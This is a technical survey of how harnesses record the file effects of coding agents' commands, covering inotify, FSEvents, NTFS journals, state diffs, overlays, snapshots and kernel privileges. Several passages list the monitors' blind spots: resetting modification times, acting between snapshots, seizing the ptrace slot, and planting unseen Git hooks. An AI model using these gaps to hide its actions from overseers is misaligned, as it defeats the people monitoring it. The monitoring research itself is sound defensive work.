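In Apple's guide, last updated in 2012, an event is mainly a notice that something in a directory has changed. To find out what changed, the program reading events lists the directory and compares it with a saved snapshot of names and modification times. A temporary file deleted before that listing may therefore leave only a sign that its directory changed.

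FSEvents also keeps a history of numbered events on disk. A harness could record the latest event number before a command and later request everything since then, even if its reader wasn't running in the meantime.

Apple's *bsd/vfs/vfs_fsevents.c* sets the default maximum for the macOS kernel's own event store at 4,096 events, a quarter of the inotify limit above. Rescans can also be unnecessary. In *FSEvents vs Endpoint Security Framework for a macOS file-operation audit product*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, one developer described frequent requests to rescan external drives when nothing along the path had changed.

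Elliott, the Apple engineer who answered, compared FSEvents with Endpoint Security, a macOS framework that reports system calls to security tools. Endpoint Security numbers its messages separately for each event type, so a gap in the numbers shows exactly how many events were lost, while the FSEvents flags show only that some are missing.

### Two interfaces on Windows

ReadDirectoryChangesW can watch a directory and all its subdirectories. Windows collects changes in a buffer between calls, and the buffer's size is fixed at the first call. Microsoft's *ReadDirectoryChangesW function (winbase.h)* explains that when the buffer overflows, Windows discards everything in it. inotify, by comparison, keeps the events it has already queued.

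Each change record in the buffer takes 12 bytes plus two bytes for every character of the path. A record with a 40-character path takes 92 bytes, so a 64 KB buffer holds about 700 of them.

NTFS, the standard Windows file system, adds a record to its change journal whenever a file on the volume changes, whether or not a program is reading the journal. A harness could note the current position in the journal before running a command and read from there afterwards.

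NTFS merges repeated changes until the file closes. In an example from Microsoft's *Change Journal Records*, a program writes to a file, sets its timestamp, writes again, truncates it, writes a third time and closes it. These six operations produce four records, because the second and third writes add no new kind of change. The final record lists all the kinds of change but not their order.

The journal can also lose old records, because NTFS periodically trims it once it exceeds its maximum size by a set margin, according to Microsoft's *Creating, Modifying, and Deleting a Change Journal*. Microsoft's *File Systems*, from the Windows 2000 era, gives a record size of roughly 80 to 100 bytes, so a 32 MB journal would hold at least 320,000 records. If creating, writing and closing a small file takes three records, that is enough for about 100,000 new files, though changes made by other programs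 on the volume also take up space in the journal.

### What a reader must do after a loss

All five interfaces have a way to show that their events are incomplete. Microsoft's *READ_USN_JOURNAL_DATA_V0 structure (winioctl.h)* documents the journal's two signals.

| API | Signal | Meaning | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|
| inotify | `IN_Q_OVERFLOW` | The queue was full and the kernel dropped events | Rescan all watched directories |
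| fanotify | `FAN_Q_OVERFLOW` | The queue was full and the kernel dropped events | Rescan everything marked |
| FSEvents | `MustScanSubDirs` | macOS merged events from a directory and its subdirectories | Rescan that directory and everything below it |
| FSEvents | `KernelDropped` or `UserDropped` | Events were lost between the kernel and the daemon's readers | Rescan all watched directories |
| ReadDirectoryChangesW | Success with zero bytes, or `ERROR_NOTIFY_ENUM_DIR` | Windows couldn't record all the changes | List the whole watched tree |
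| NTFS change journal | `ERROR_JOURNAL_ENTRY_DELETED` | NTFS deleted records that the reader still needed | Rescan the volume |
| NTFS change journal | An error because the journal has a new ID | Someone stopped or recreated the journal, so records may be missing | Rescan the volume |

A rescan finds only the files that exist now. The program reading the events has to compare those files with an earlier snapshot to identify deletions and edits, so a harness that relies on file events needs a state diff as a backup. The comparison can't recover temporary files, reads or the order of changes, and it takes longer on larger trees.

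Programs don't always handle these signals correctly. In *Rescan events from the notify crate are not being handled*, bvinc reported that the build tool Buck2 ignored the overflow signal in its default configuration, which left it with an incorrect view of the file system. A recorder with the same bug would produce a log that looked complete but was missing events.

### How quickly a queue fills

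The overflow formula for eBPF buffers becomes simpler here, because the limit is a number of events and a stalled reader removes none:

milliseconds to overflow = 1,000 × queue size / events per second

The `cp` test provides a demanding example. Suppose the reader requests three types of event, `IN_CREATE`, `IN_MODIFY` and `IN_CLOSE_WRITE`, and each copied file produces one of each. At 14,600 files a second, the rate is 43,800 events a second, and a queue of 16,384 events lasts

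1,000 × 16,384 / 43,800 = 374 milliseconds

Copying all 15,200 files would produce 45,600 events. If the reader stalled for the whole copy, the queue would hold the first 16,384 events and the remaining 64% would be lost.

| Events per second | Time to fill a 16,384-event queue |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16,384 ms |
| 10,000 | 1,638 ms |
| 43,800 | 374 ms |
| 100,000 | 164 ms |

For comparison, Elliott guessed that programs on a Mac normally open between 100 and 1,000 files a second, and that a hostile process could easily exceed 10,000. At normal rates, a reader could therefore stall for many seconds without losing anything. Installing a package from a local cache or switching between distant Git branches could come much closer to the `cp` rate. The reader is also busiest then, because it has to add watches to the new directories and list their contents.

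A queue of 65,536 events would hold the entire copy, but a larger queue doesn't help against a sustained overload. When Jiang and colleagues gave Sysdig, LTTng and auditd the largest buffers their test machine could support, the recorders still lost 88%, 52% and 99% of events respectively at 1.6 million events a second per core. An ordinary build produces events at a far lower rate.

### Overflow in practice

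No controlled study appears to have measured how often file-event queues overflow during builds, package installations or branch switches, or how much watching files slows these operations. *FileGram* (2026), which uses records of file activity to personalise agents, describes the overhead as negligible but doesn't measure it. Low overhead is plausible because the kernel only queues a small record, and the command doesn't wait for that record to be read.

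The best practical evidence comes from Watchman, Meta's file-watching service. Watchman's *Troubleshooting* identifies small inotify limits on Linux as the most common cause of recrawls, the full rescans Watchman does after it loses track of the files. macOS has a similar limit that users can't adjust directly. The guide gives no rates, so overflows may still be rare.

Watchman uses a dedicated thread to empty the queue as fast as possible. If the queue still overflows, Watchman treats every file as modified, according to its *Installation* page. This is safe for a build tool, which then does some unnecessary work. A recorder of effects can't do the same, because its log would show one command changing every file in the project.

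Some builds put little load on the event queue. Compiling a large Go program can produce hundreds of write events, according to the source code of fsnotify, a file-watching library for Go. Those events would fill only a few percent of a 16,384-event queue, even if the reader stalled.

### Coverage compared with system-call recorders

File-event APIs report file changes made by processes outside the agent's process tree, which a recorder following that tree misses. If `docker run` starts a container that writes to the project directory, inotify reports the change because it watches the directory rather than the process. It also reports changes from the user's editor, and as with a state diff, only timing links a change to a command.

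| | inotify | fanotify | FSEvents | ReadDirectoryChangesW | NTFS change journal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole disk | Only with a watch on every directory | Yes, by file system | Yes | Yes, by volume | Yes, by volume |
| File reads | Yes | Yes | No | Only through access times | No |
| Process ID | No | Yes, with administrator rights | No | No | No |
| Memory-mapped writes | No | No | Yes | Uncertain | Probably |

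Both Linux APIs can report when a program opens or reads a file. An inotify watch on `~/.ssh` would show that something had opened a private key, and fanotify could also identify the process. Neither can show whether the process then sent the key to a server, since none of the five file-event interfaces reports network connections. They don't record process starts either, although fanotify can report that a process opened a program file to run it.

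inotify and fanotify don't report writes through mapped memory. As with ptrace, a recorder can infer only a possible change, in this case from the event for closing a file that was open for writing. FSEvents does detect mapped writes, according to Elliott, because it looks at changes on the disk rather than at the calls that caused them.

Hard links, which give one file several names, create another gap. inotify doesn't report a change to a file in a watched directory if a program makes the change through a name outside that directory. Microsoft's *ReadDirectoryChangesW reads directory changes, but what if the directory doesn't change?* (2011) describes the same problem on Windows and recommends the change journal instead. Package managers such as pnpm can hard-link files from a shared store into several projects, so an agent that edits a package file in one project may also change it in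 the others without causing an event there.

File events also don't include a file's earlier contents, so they can't show which lines a command changed or restore a file it deleted. fanotify's permission events partly solve this by making a program wait for the reader's approval before opening a file. The reader could save a copy during the wait, which would delay the command. But fanotify has no permission event for deleting or renaming a file, so a command could still delete one before the reader had copied it.

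## Comparing file state before and after a command

State diffing compares the files before and after a command. Some variants also keep the earlier contents, which file events don't include. Most variants don't slow the command itself, because they don't monitor it while it runs. The overhead comes before and after the command, and depends on how the recorder finds the few files that changed.

The cost formulas below use these quantities:

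- *N* is the number of files in the tree, and *B* is their total size.
- *n* is the number of files that Git examines.
- *k* is the number of files the command changed, and *b* is their total size.
- *m* is the time it takes to look up one file's metadata, such as its size and modification time.
- *h* is the time it takes to read and hash one megabyte. A hash is a short fingerprint that almost certainly changes when the content does.

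### Walking the tree

The simplest recorder visits every file and notes its path, size, permissions and modification time. After the command it does the same again, and any difference counts as a change. One pass takes

metadata scan = *Nm*

Metadata can mislead, so a more careful recorder also hashes every file:

hash scan = *Nm* + *Bh*

The recorder needs to scan the files only once per command if it reuses the state it saved after the previous command. But it then attributes any edits the user made between the two commands to the second one. Scanning again just before each command prevents this but doubles the scanning work.

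Neither scan keeps the old contents, so a recorder that needs them has to copy the files. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a prototype that copied a 250 MB Python project before every command that might change it, and skipped the copy for commands on a read-only list. With the copy, a `pip install` took 6.51 seconds instead of 4.69. Yan reports an overhead of 14.5%, but those two times give 39%.

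### Asking Git

Git keeps an index, a list of the tracked files with the size and times each had when Git last read it. `git status` compares this list with the disk and hashes only the files whose metadata differ. It also searches for new files, but skips any that the project's `.gitignore` file excludes. The cost is therefore roughly

Git scan = *nm* + *bh*

where *b* covers only the changed files that Git examines.

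A harness can save the old contents without touching the user's Git history by keeping a shadow repository, a second Git repository for the same files. At each step that changes files, Bui's agent OpenDev runs `git add .` in its shadow repository to store the contents of new and changed files, then `git write-tree` to save a listing of the whole project. OpenDev can later compare this listing with another or use it to restore files. It copies the user's `.gitignore` into the shadow repository, so its snapshots leave out build output.

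*Tracybot* (2026), which traces code written by an agent back to the prompts that produced it, stores hidden snapshot commits in the user's own repository. It takes one snapshot just before the agent's edits and one right after, so that it doesn't attribute the developer's changes to the agent.

### Reading an OverlayFS upper layer

OverlayFS is a Linux filesystem that presents two directories as one. The lower directory is read-only, and the upper one receives all changes. When a command modifies a file from the lower directory, the kernel first copies the whole file to the upper one, a step called copy-up. New files go straight to the upper directory, and a deletion leaves a marker there called a whiteout. The upper directory is thus a list of what changed, and the old contents are still in the lower one. If copying a megabyte takes *c*, the cost is about

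overlay diff = *km* + *bc*

where *b* is now the size of the existing files that the command modified. The copying takes place while the command runs, so this variant can slow the command, whereas a scan can't. At some point the harness also has to merge the upper directory into the real project.

### Comparing snapshots

Btrfs and ZFS are copy-on-write filesystems. They write changed data to a new place on the disk and keep the old blocks for as long as a snapshot refers to them. Taking a snapshot therefore copies no file contents, and when the filesystem compares two snapshots, it can skip the parts they share. If a snapshot takes *S* and reporting one changed file takes *d*, the cost is

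snapshot diff = *S* + *kd*

*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) puts *S* at 10 to 100 milliseconds for Btrfs and for LVM, a Linux volume manager. But the files must already be on such a filesystem. Zhong and colleagues point out that a developer whose disk uses Ext4, a common Linux default, would first have to move the data.

### A project with 50,000 files

Suppose a JavaScript project has 2,000 source files (20 MB) and a `node_modules` folder with 48,000 files (480 MB), which `.gitignore` excludes. Assume that *m* and *d* are each 10 microseconds and *h* is 2 milliseconds per megabyte. Yan's copying time gives a *c* of 7.3 milliseconds per megabyte. The agent runs either a test that modifies five source files totaling 1 MB, or a first `npm install`, which creates all of `node_modules` and modifies a 1 MB lock file.

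| Method | After the test | After the installation | Finds the new dependency files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata scan | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | Yes |
| Hash scan | 1.5 s | 1.5 s | Yes |
| Git scan | 0.02 s | 0.02 s | No |
| Overlay diff | 0.01 s | 0.49 s | Yes |
| Snapshot diff | 0.01–0.1 s | 0.49–0.58 s | Yes |

Git is fast here because it ignores 96% of the files. If it included the dependency folder, it would take about as long as the metadata scan. The overlay and the snapshots are fast because the test changed so little, and they lose most of their speed advantage when a command creates tens of thousands of files.

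Over an average cloud-agent session of 17 shell calls, scanning metadata once per call adds 8.5 seconds in total, and hashing files once per call adds about 26 seconds. Copying all 500 MB before each call would add about a minute. A harness can avoid part of this delay by comparing files while the model generates its next response, as long as the model doesn't need the result.

The assumed times are for metadata that is already in memory. The first scan after a restart takes longer because it has to read the metadata from disk.

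### What the final state can't show

A state diff has no queue of events, so nothing can overflow. However fast a command writes, the files that remain afterwards are all there for the recorder to find. The loss has another cause, which is that many different sequences of actions end in the same state. Suppose a package's installation script does the following:

1. It reads the user's SSH key and copies it to `/tmp/k`.
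2. It sends `/tmp/k` to a server and deletes the file.
3. It empties `notes.md`, then writes the text back with one line changed.
4. It adds a line to `config.json`.

A diff of the entire disk contains one changed line in `notes.md` and one new line in `config.json`. It omits the read, the connection and the temporary file, so nothing in it suggests a theft. It also omits the moment when `notes.md` was empty, which could matter if another program read the file then. It doesn't record the order of the two edits or the process that made them.

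The longer a command runs, the more intermediate changes a before-and-after diff can miss. A ten-minute test suite gets a single diff, just as a `touch` does. The recorder could take extra snapshots during a long command to catch some intermediate versions, but a file that exists for 50 milliseconds will usually be created and deleted between two snapshots.

### Changes that a diff misses or invents

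Ignored files are the largest gap in the Git variants. In the example above, the Git scan reported the modified lock file but none of the 48,000 files that the installer created. Zhong and colleagues note that the files people exclude are often large or sensitive, such as files with passwords. The Git variants also miss changes to Git's own directory, `.git`. *AgentRewind*'s workspace snapshots leave out the contents of `.git`, empty directories, and all permission bits except the executable one. An agent could therefore install a Git hook, a script in `.git` that runs automatically at every commit, without the snapshots showing it. The agent can also delete or overwrite the history in an ordinary `.git` directory.

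A metadata scan misses an edit that leaves both the size and the modification time unchanged. Programs can set the modification time themselves, and `tar` and `cp -p` routinely restore old ones. If a script changes `port=8080` to `port=9090` and then resets the time, the scans before and after match. Unix filesystems also store a change time, which the kernel updates on every write and which ordinary programs can't set directly. Comparing change times as well catches nearly all such edits. A hash scan detects them from the file contents, without relying on times.

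A metadata scan can also report a change when a file's content is the same, as it does after `touch` updates the modification time. Git hashes the file and finds no difference in content. But of a file's permissions, Git records only whether it is executable, so it reports nothing when a command makes a private key readable to every user on the machine.

Copy-up can make an overlay show changes that a command did not make. A file can be in the upper directory because a program opened it for writing but wrote nothing, or because a command changed only its permissions. Renaming a file from the lower directory produces a full copy under the new name and a whiteout under the old one, which looks like a deletion and a new file. The recorder has to compare the upper and lower directories to determine what changed.

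Copy-up can also be slow. Changing one byte in a 1 GB database copies the whole file, which would take about seven seconds at Yan's rate. Dong and colleagues' sandbox, DeltaBox, avoids this by using reflink, an XFS filesystem feature that lets two files share disk blocks. An edit then duplicates only the 4 KB blocks it touches.

Comparing disk scans or directory-tree snapshots from before and after a command also picks up changes made by other programs in that interval, such as the user's editor, a file-synchronization service or a server started by an earlier command. An overlay can separate these changes, since only programs that use its combined view write to its upper directory. But if a Docker container mounts the real project directory, the container's changes bypass the overlay, while a scan of that directory would find them.

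Files can also change while a scan is running, so the scan may record a combination of file states that never existed at the same time. A filesystem snapshot avoids this problem because it captures all the files at one moment.

### How little a step changes

DeltaBox is a sandbox for agents that try several solutions to a problem and return to an earlier state when one fails. It has to save the files and the memory of running processes after nearly every action, so its developers measured how much each action changes. In runs of SWE-Search, an agent that explores different repairs for bugs in real Python projects, an action changed on average about 0.005% of the file state and 12.2% of the process memory.

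When 0.005% of the bytes change, a recorder that hashes everything reads about 20,000 bytes for each changed byte. The figure probably doesn't apply to commands that install the projects' dependencies, because the test machines already had them.

The DeltaBox developers compared their system with existing ways to save an agent's state. The ranges in this table are rough.

| Method | Time to save | Time to restore | Extra data written grows with |
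|---|---|---|---|
| Git worktree | 100 ms–1 s | 100 ms–1 s | Files |
| Copying the directory | 100 ms–10 s | 100 ms–10 s | Directory size |
| Docker commit and restart | 50 ms–10 s | 1–10 s | Size of the changed layer |
| Btrfs or LVM snapshot | 10–100 ms | 10 ms–1 s | Little |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms | 4 KB blocks |

Unlike the other four, DeltaBox also saves process memory, which takes almost all of its 10.83 milliseconds; the file part takes 0.07 milliseconds. DeltaBox extends OverlayFS so that it can freeze the current upper layer and put an empty one on top while programs keep their files open. Standard OverlayFS fixes its layers when it is mounted. In the same tests, an `rsync` copy that shares unchanged files with the previous one took 143.4 milliseconds.

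These times are for saving state, not for listing changes. But each frozen layer contains only the files that one step touched, so a harness could read it as that step's diff. The layers cover only the project the agent is working on, so they don't record changes elsewhere in the virtual machine.

Many steps change nothing. In one DeltaBox test, 77% of the checkpoints followed read-only actions such as `grep` and `cat`. A recorder could save time by skipping the diff after such commands, but it would have to recognize them by their text, and a wrong guess would miss a change. DeltaBox has an optional mode that skips the memory checkpoint for commands on a read-only list, but it still freezes the file layer if the command wrote anything, so a wrong guess loses no file changes. A harness with an overlay could likewise skip the diff only when the command wrote nothing, because checking whether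 the upper directory is empty takes almost no time.

### YoloFS and BranchFS on a kernel build

YoloFS holds back an agent's changes and shows the agent a list of changed files after each command. Zhong and colleagues designed it to avoid two weaknesses of OverlayFS. OverlayFS makes a full copy on every rename. YoloFS stores file contents separately from paths, so a rename changes only an entry in memory. OverlayFS also needs another layer for each snapshot, so the kernel has to search through more layers as snapshots accumulate. YoloFS keeps one current view and marks each snapshot in a journal.

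YoloFS records more than a state diff does, because its journal lists every creation, deletion and rename in order. The journal therefore keeps the name of a temporary file that the list of net changes leaves out, but it doesn't have an entry for each write.

The main performance test imitated a kernel developer's routine on a 16-core machine. It set up a working copy of the Linux source code and built the kernel. Then, for each patch in a series, it searched and edited files, rebuilt the kernel and made a Git commit. YoloFS took as long as plain Ext4, apart from 3.5 seconds at the end to move more than 100,000 files to the real filesystem, or about 35 microseconds per file. OverlayFS was 18% slower than YoloFS because its file operations took longer and each snapshot required a remount.

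BranchFS, a research filesystem that also gives agents separate workspaces, added more than two minutes to a build that normally takes 20 seconds. A bug then stopped it from going any further. At more than 140 seconds, the build would exceed the default time limit in Fan and colleagues' harness. BranchFS runs as an ordinary program, so the kernel has to pass it requests and wait for answers. Operations such as creating or renaming a file took more than 20 times as long as on the other filesystems.

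In a separate test that repeatedly changed ten files, OverlayFS failed at about 50 snapshots because the list of layers became too long for the mount command. An agent session can easily contain more than 50 commands, so a harness that gives each command its own layer has to merge old layers periodically.

The YoloFS developers also tested whether an agent uses a diff. They wrote 11 small tasks in which a routine command does hidden damage, such as a code formatter that deletes documentation. On its own, Claude Code noticed a problem in only one. When YoloFS showed it the changed files after each command, it undid the damage in eight. It accepted the changes in the other three, so an agent can see an accurate diff and still misjudge which changes the user wanted. In one of these, a deployment script copied the source folder to a staging area and deleted the original, and Claude took this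 to be normal for a deployment.

### Inferring causes from snapshots

Yu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-effective Attack Forensics by Recording and Correlating File System Changes*, tried to recover from snapshots what a diff normally leaves out: which program, file or server caused a change. They built a tool called ARTISAN for smart-home hubs and other devices with too little storage for a full event log. It works in four steps:

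1. ZFS takes a snapshot every minute, and the command `zfs diff` lists the files that a program created, modified, deleted or renamed since the last one.
2. Parsers for 25 file types, and others for compiled programs, extract file paths, web addresses and function calls from the changed files.
3. An investigator names a suspicious file, and a set of logical rules links it to others. If a script contains an instruction to write to `/tmp/secret.txt`, one rule links the script to that file. If two files share content, another rule links them as a possible copy.
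4. ARTISAN gives a possible copy more weight when few other files contain the shared content, and it removes files with only a weak connection to the suspicious one.

The researchers staged 16 known attacks on three hubs, a phone and a laptop. On average, 93.9% of the files and addresses in ARTISAN's results belonged to the attack (precision), and the results included 98.8% of the attack's files and addresses (recall). With eAudit, the fast eBPF recorder, the figures were 75.1% and 95.6%. ARTISAN had higher precision mainly because it compares contents. An event log shows that a program received data from 86 connections and then wrote a file, but not which connection the file's data came from.

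ARTISAN used 3.68% as much processor time as the Postmark benchmark it was recording. eAudit used 5.50%, and CLARION, which uses auditd, used 45.52%. The paper's headline figure of 8.08% is ARTISAN's overhead as a percentage of CLARION's. On the laptop, a week of ARTISAN's records took 3.5 GB, compared with 8.5 GB for eAudit's.

These results are limited evidence about coding agents. Recall was measured over the files and addresses that mattered to an attack, not over all the effects of a command. On the two laptop attacks, which are the closest to a developer's machine, ARTISAN's recall was 90% and 91%, compared with about 97% for eAudit, because the attackers injected code into running processes and this left nothing in the files. A path in a script also shows only what the script could do. If a build script contains a branch that reads the SSH key, the rules link the script to the key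 whether or not that branch ran.

The most serious objection to snapshots is that they miss what happens between them. Houssel and colleagues point out that an attacker can carry out the critical steps between two snapshots and leave no evidence, and that snapshots don't record process or network activity at all. Yu and colleagues concede that if a program rewrote a file several times within a minute, ARTISAN would capture only the last version, but they reply that the attacks in commonly used test collections don't do this. Some of those attacks do delete their files within the minute, and for these they rely on a ZFS setting that they say keeps the contents of deleted files.

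Compilers and test suites routinely create and delete temporary files between snapshots, with no intent to hide anything. A one-minute interval is also far too long for a coding agent. Zhu and colleagues found that the median Bash call in Claude Code took less than a second, so one interval could cover many commands. A harness can instead take snapshots at the start and end of each command to show which command was running when a change occurred. It also needs event tracing to record what happened during the command.

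## Privileges, kernel settings and operating systems each method needs

Event tracing usually needs more privileges than comparing files does. A metadata scan or `git status` needs only permission to read the project, so it works wherever the agent can run. Most other methods need an administrator's help, and some also need a kernel built with particular options.

Linux divides the administrator's privileges into about 40 capabilities, which a process can hold separately. The *capabilities(7)* manual page describes those that matter to a recorder.

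| Capability | What it permits |
|---|---|
| `CAP_AUDIT_CONTROL` | Changing audit rules, turning auditing on or off, reading its status |
| `CAP_AUDIT_READ` (Linux 3.16) | Reading audit records through a multicast socket |
| `CAP_BPF` (Linux 5.8) | Privileged eBPF operations |
| `CAP_PERFMON` (Linux 5.8) | Performance monitoring, including the eBPF operations related to it |
| `CAP_SYS_PTRACE` | Tracing arbitrary processes and reading their memory |
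| `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` | Mounting filesystems, full use of fanotify, everything that `CAP_BPF` and `CAP_PERFMON` permit, and much else |

### A Linux laptop with administrator rights

All five methods can work on a laptop whose owner can use `sudo`. Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL) installs auditd by default, while Ubuntu offers it as a separate package. A harness needs `CAP_AUDIT_CONTROL` to add a rule or read the counter of lost records.

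The kernel keeps one list of audit rules for the whole machine. It acts on the first rule that matches a system call, so an exclusion that another product loaded earlier can suppress the harness's events. A service that reloads its rules may delete the harness's rule. An administrator can make the rules immutable, after which nobody can add a rule until the machine restarts.

Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a security product that companies install on employees' machines, used to load its own audit rules on Linux. Microsoft stopped supporting auditd as an event source in version 101.2408.0000 and now uses an eBPF sensor, which it says reduces conflicts between applications. If the old audit rules are immutable, they stay active after the change until a restart, and an administrator may also have to delete `/etc/audit/rules.d/mdatp.rules`.

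Several eBPF tools can attach to the same hook, so Defender and a harness's recorder can run together, though each adds overhead. Microsoft warns that Defender's eBPF sensor may cause crashes on RHEL 8.1 with SAP software and on two kernel builds for Oracle Linux 8.8. Where eBPF is unavailable, Defender falls back to a source that reports process starts and exits but not deletions, renames or network sockets.

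### Kernel versions for eBPF

An eBPF recorder needs `CAP_BPF` and `CAP_PERFMON`, or `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` on kernels older than 5.8. The minimum kernel versions below come from Houssel and colleagues. The last column shows which program types need BTF (BPF Type Format), a description of the kernel's data structures that can be included when building the kernel.

| Program type | Minimum kernel | Needs BTF |
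|---|---|---|
| Kprobe | 4.1 | No |
| Tracepoint | 4.7 | No |
| Tracing (fentry and fexit) | 5.5 | Yes |
| LSM | 5.7 | Yes |
| LSM, attached to one cgroup | 6.0 | Yes |

The kernel has BTF if the file `/sys/kernel/btf/vmlinux` exists. BTF also lets one compiled recorder work on many kernels. eAudit instead uses BCC, a toolkit that compiles the eBPF programs on each machine and normally needs the kernel's header files there.

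Individual eBPF features can raise the minimum kernel version. The ring buffer arrived in Linux 5.8, and AgentLoupe, by Bao and colleagues, uses a loop function added in 5.17. But vendors also copy new features into old kernels. Defender's eBPF sensor, for example, supports RHEL 7.6, whose kernel is numbered 3.10. So a recorder should test for the features it needs instead of comparing version numbers.

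### LSM programs on Ubuntu

Sekar and colleagues used only tracepoints in eAudit because, as they wrote in 2024, LSM hooks on Ubuntu required rebuilding the kernel. The hooks are still off by default in Ubuntu 26.04 because `bpf` isn't in the list of security modules that start at boot. The standard kernel includes the necessary code, so enabling them doesn't require a rebuild. Users can add `bpf` to the list in the boot loader's settings and restart, as Rostecki noted in *Adding bpf to CONFIG_LSM in 5.13 kernels*. The setting replaces the whole list, so it must also name the existing modules. With `lsm=bpf` alone, the machine would start without AppArmor, Ubuntu's main access-control system.

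On an unchanged Ubuntu system, an LSM program attaches without an error but never runs, according to *append bpf to CONFIG_LSM* (Bobrowski, 2026). A recorder that relies on one would appear to start normally but log nothing. It can detect this by opening a test file at startup and checking that the event arrives.

According to Ubuntu's own records, it disabled the LSM hooks for performance reasons. Starting the module used to add an indirect function call at every security hook, but Linux 6.12 removed that overhead. Sekar and colleagues had suspected that Ubuntu disabled the hooks because a faulty LSM program can block legitimate operations. Other distributions, including RHEL, Fedora, SUSE, Debian and Arch, start the module by default, according to a patch description on Ubuntu's kernel mailing list.

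Bobrowski proposed on 7 September 2026 that Ubuntu do the same. Bader (2026) had rejected the first version three days earlier in *NACK/Cmnt*, but only because its emails weren't linked in one thread.

The boot setting doesn't help if the kernel was built without BPF LSM, as the Raspberry Pi kernel for Ubuntu 24.04 was (Haefliger, 2026, *CONFIG_BPF_LSM not enabled in linux-raspi arm64 kernel*). Tracepoints and kprobes don't need BPF LSM. AgentLoupe, for example, ran on Ubuntu 26.04 with kprobes.

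### Recording on Linux without administrator rights

A harness normally needs no capability to trace a command it starts. The exception depends on Yama, a security module whose `ptrace_scope` setting has four values:

- At 0, a process can trace others that belong to the same user.
- At 1, the default on Ubuntu, it can trace its own descendants, which is enough for `strace -f`.
- At 2, it needs `CAP_SYS_PTRACE`, even to trace a child.
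- At 3, nobody can trace anything, and only a restart can change the setting.

Not every system runs Yama. An older bug report, openSUSE's *bpf lsm enabled but not included in LSM list*, shows a machine without it.

The harness should start each command under the tracer instead of attaching later. A process can have only one tracer at a time, and Houssel and colleagues point out that a malicious process can fill that slot itself to keep a recorder out.

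inotify needs only permission to read the watched files and directories. fanotify required `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` until Linux 5.13, when the kernel began to offer ordinary users a limited version. Apart from lacking whole-filesystem marks and process IDs, that version can't make a program wait for permission, according to Linux man-pages. It therefore has little advantage over inotify for a harness. With either version, several programs can watch the same files, so a virus scanner that uses fanotify doesn't lock out a recorder.

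An ordinary user can also mount an overlay by first creating a user namespace, a group of processes in which that user has administrator rights over a limited set of resources. Users have been able to create one without any capability since Linux 3.8, and to mount OverlayFS inside one since Linux 5.11.

Some distributions restrict user namespaces. In Ubuntu 24.04, AppArmor denies capabilities inside the namespace to programs without a suitable profile, so the mount fails. An administrator can install a profile for the harness or turn the restriction off. Debian before version 11 blocked user namespaces for ordinary users, and RHEL 7 sets the maximum number of user namespaces to zero by default.

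### An unprivileged container

A container shares the host's kernel, and its runtime usually restricts which kernel operations programs can use. By default, Docker removes most capabilities and adds a seccomp filter that blocks certain system calls.

auditd can't record from inside such a container, because the kernel accepts audit rules only from the host's original user and process namespaces. Docker does grant `CAP_AUDIT_WRITE` by default, but this only lets programs add their own messages to the audit log. An eBPF recorder can't start either, because the filter blocks the `bpf` system call. Both methods can still record the container from the host, where an eBPF recorder can select its events by cgroup.

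ptrace works inside the container on Linux 4.8 or later. On older kernels, a tracer could bypass the seccomp filter, so Docker blocked the call. A platform with a stricter filter may still block it. Where a customer has no access to the host, as in serverless containers, Houssel and colleagues consider ptrace the only way to capture system calls. Alastor, a research system, uses strace for this reason.

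inotify also works, but Docker's filter blocks even the limited version of fanotify. Containers with their own user namespace and a more permissive filter have another option since Linux 6.16, the release to which the Linux kernel history dates the change. Goldstein's patch *fanotify: support watching filesystems and mounts inside userns* (2025) lets a namespace's administrator mark a whole filesystem, provided that someone mounted the filesystem in that namespace. In Goldstein's test for the change, *selftests/fs/mount-notify* (2025), the kernel has to allow marks on a temporary filesystem mounted inside and refuse one on the original root filesystem.

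A project directory shared from the host would normally fail this condition. The condition guards against a risk raised by a reviewer of an earlier version, who warned in *Re: fanotify: support watching filesystems and mounts inside userns* that a container given access to the host's `/etc` directory could observe every access to the host's password files. An overlay that the harness mounts inside the namespace should meet the condition, though Goldstein's test doesn't cover that case.

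Docker's filter blocks overlay mounts too, but the harness can still scan files or use Git. Run from the host, `docker diff` lists the files that changed in the container's writable layer, but it leaves out directories shared from the host, which often include the project.

### Hosted continuous integration and cloud sandboxes

Continuous-integration (CI) services build and test code on machines they start for each job. A recorder's capabilities there depend mainly on whether the job gets a virtual machine or a container.

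GitHub's standard Linux runners are virtual machines on which a job can use `sudo` without a password, so it can install auditd or start an eBPF recorder. It can't usefully change a boot setting, because a restart interrupts the job. Bobrowski lists cloud images and managed Kubernetes nodes among the systems whose boot settings are fixed before the first start. On a standard Ubuntu image of this kind, a recorder should use tracepoints or kprobes instead of LSM programs.

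The provider usually deletes the machine after the job, so the job must upload the log before it ends.

A container-based sandbox has the same limits as an unprivileged container. gVisor adds further limits because it handles a command's system calls in a program outside the host's kernel. Commands inside gVisor can't load eBPF programs into the host's kernel, and an eBPF recorder on the host captures gVisor's own system calls instead of the command's. gVisor can send trace events to a monitoring program, but only the sandbox provider can turn this on.

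### A microVM with its own kernel

A microVM is a small virtual machine that starts quickly and often runs a single agent session. Firecracker is a widely used program for running microVMs. The agent can have full administrator rights inside the microVM without having any on the host.

Those rights don't guarantee that a recorder works, because whoever builds the kernel decides what it contains. These build options matter most:

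- `CONFIG_AUDITSYSCALL` for audit rules on system calls
- `CONFIG_BPF_SYSCALL` for eBPF, and `CONFIG_DEBUG_INFO_BTF` for BTF
- `CONFIG_FANOTIFY` for fanotify
- `CONFIG_OVERLAY_FS` for overlays

A minimal kernel may leave out any of them. If the customer can't replace the kernel, ptrace, inotify and file scans are the safest choices.

eBPF programs and audit rules on the host can't trace system calls inside a microVM. They show only the virtual machine's process using a disk image and sending network packets. But the host can compare snapshots of the virtual disk and log network traffic without installing anything in the microVM.

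### macOS

macOS supports neither Linux auditd nor eBPF, and its version of ptrace can't stop a program at each system call. Apple has also deprecated macOS's older audit system and turned it off by default. FSEvents and file scans work without administrator rights, although the user may have to approve access to protected folders such as Documents.

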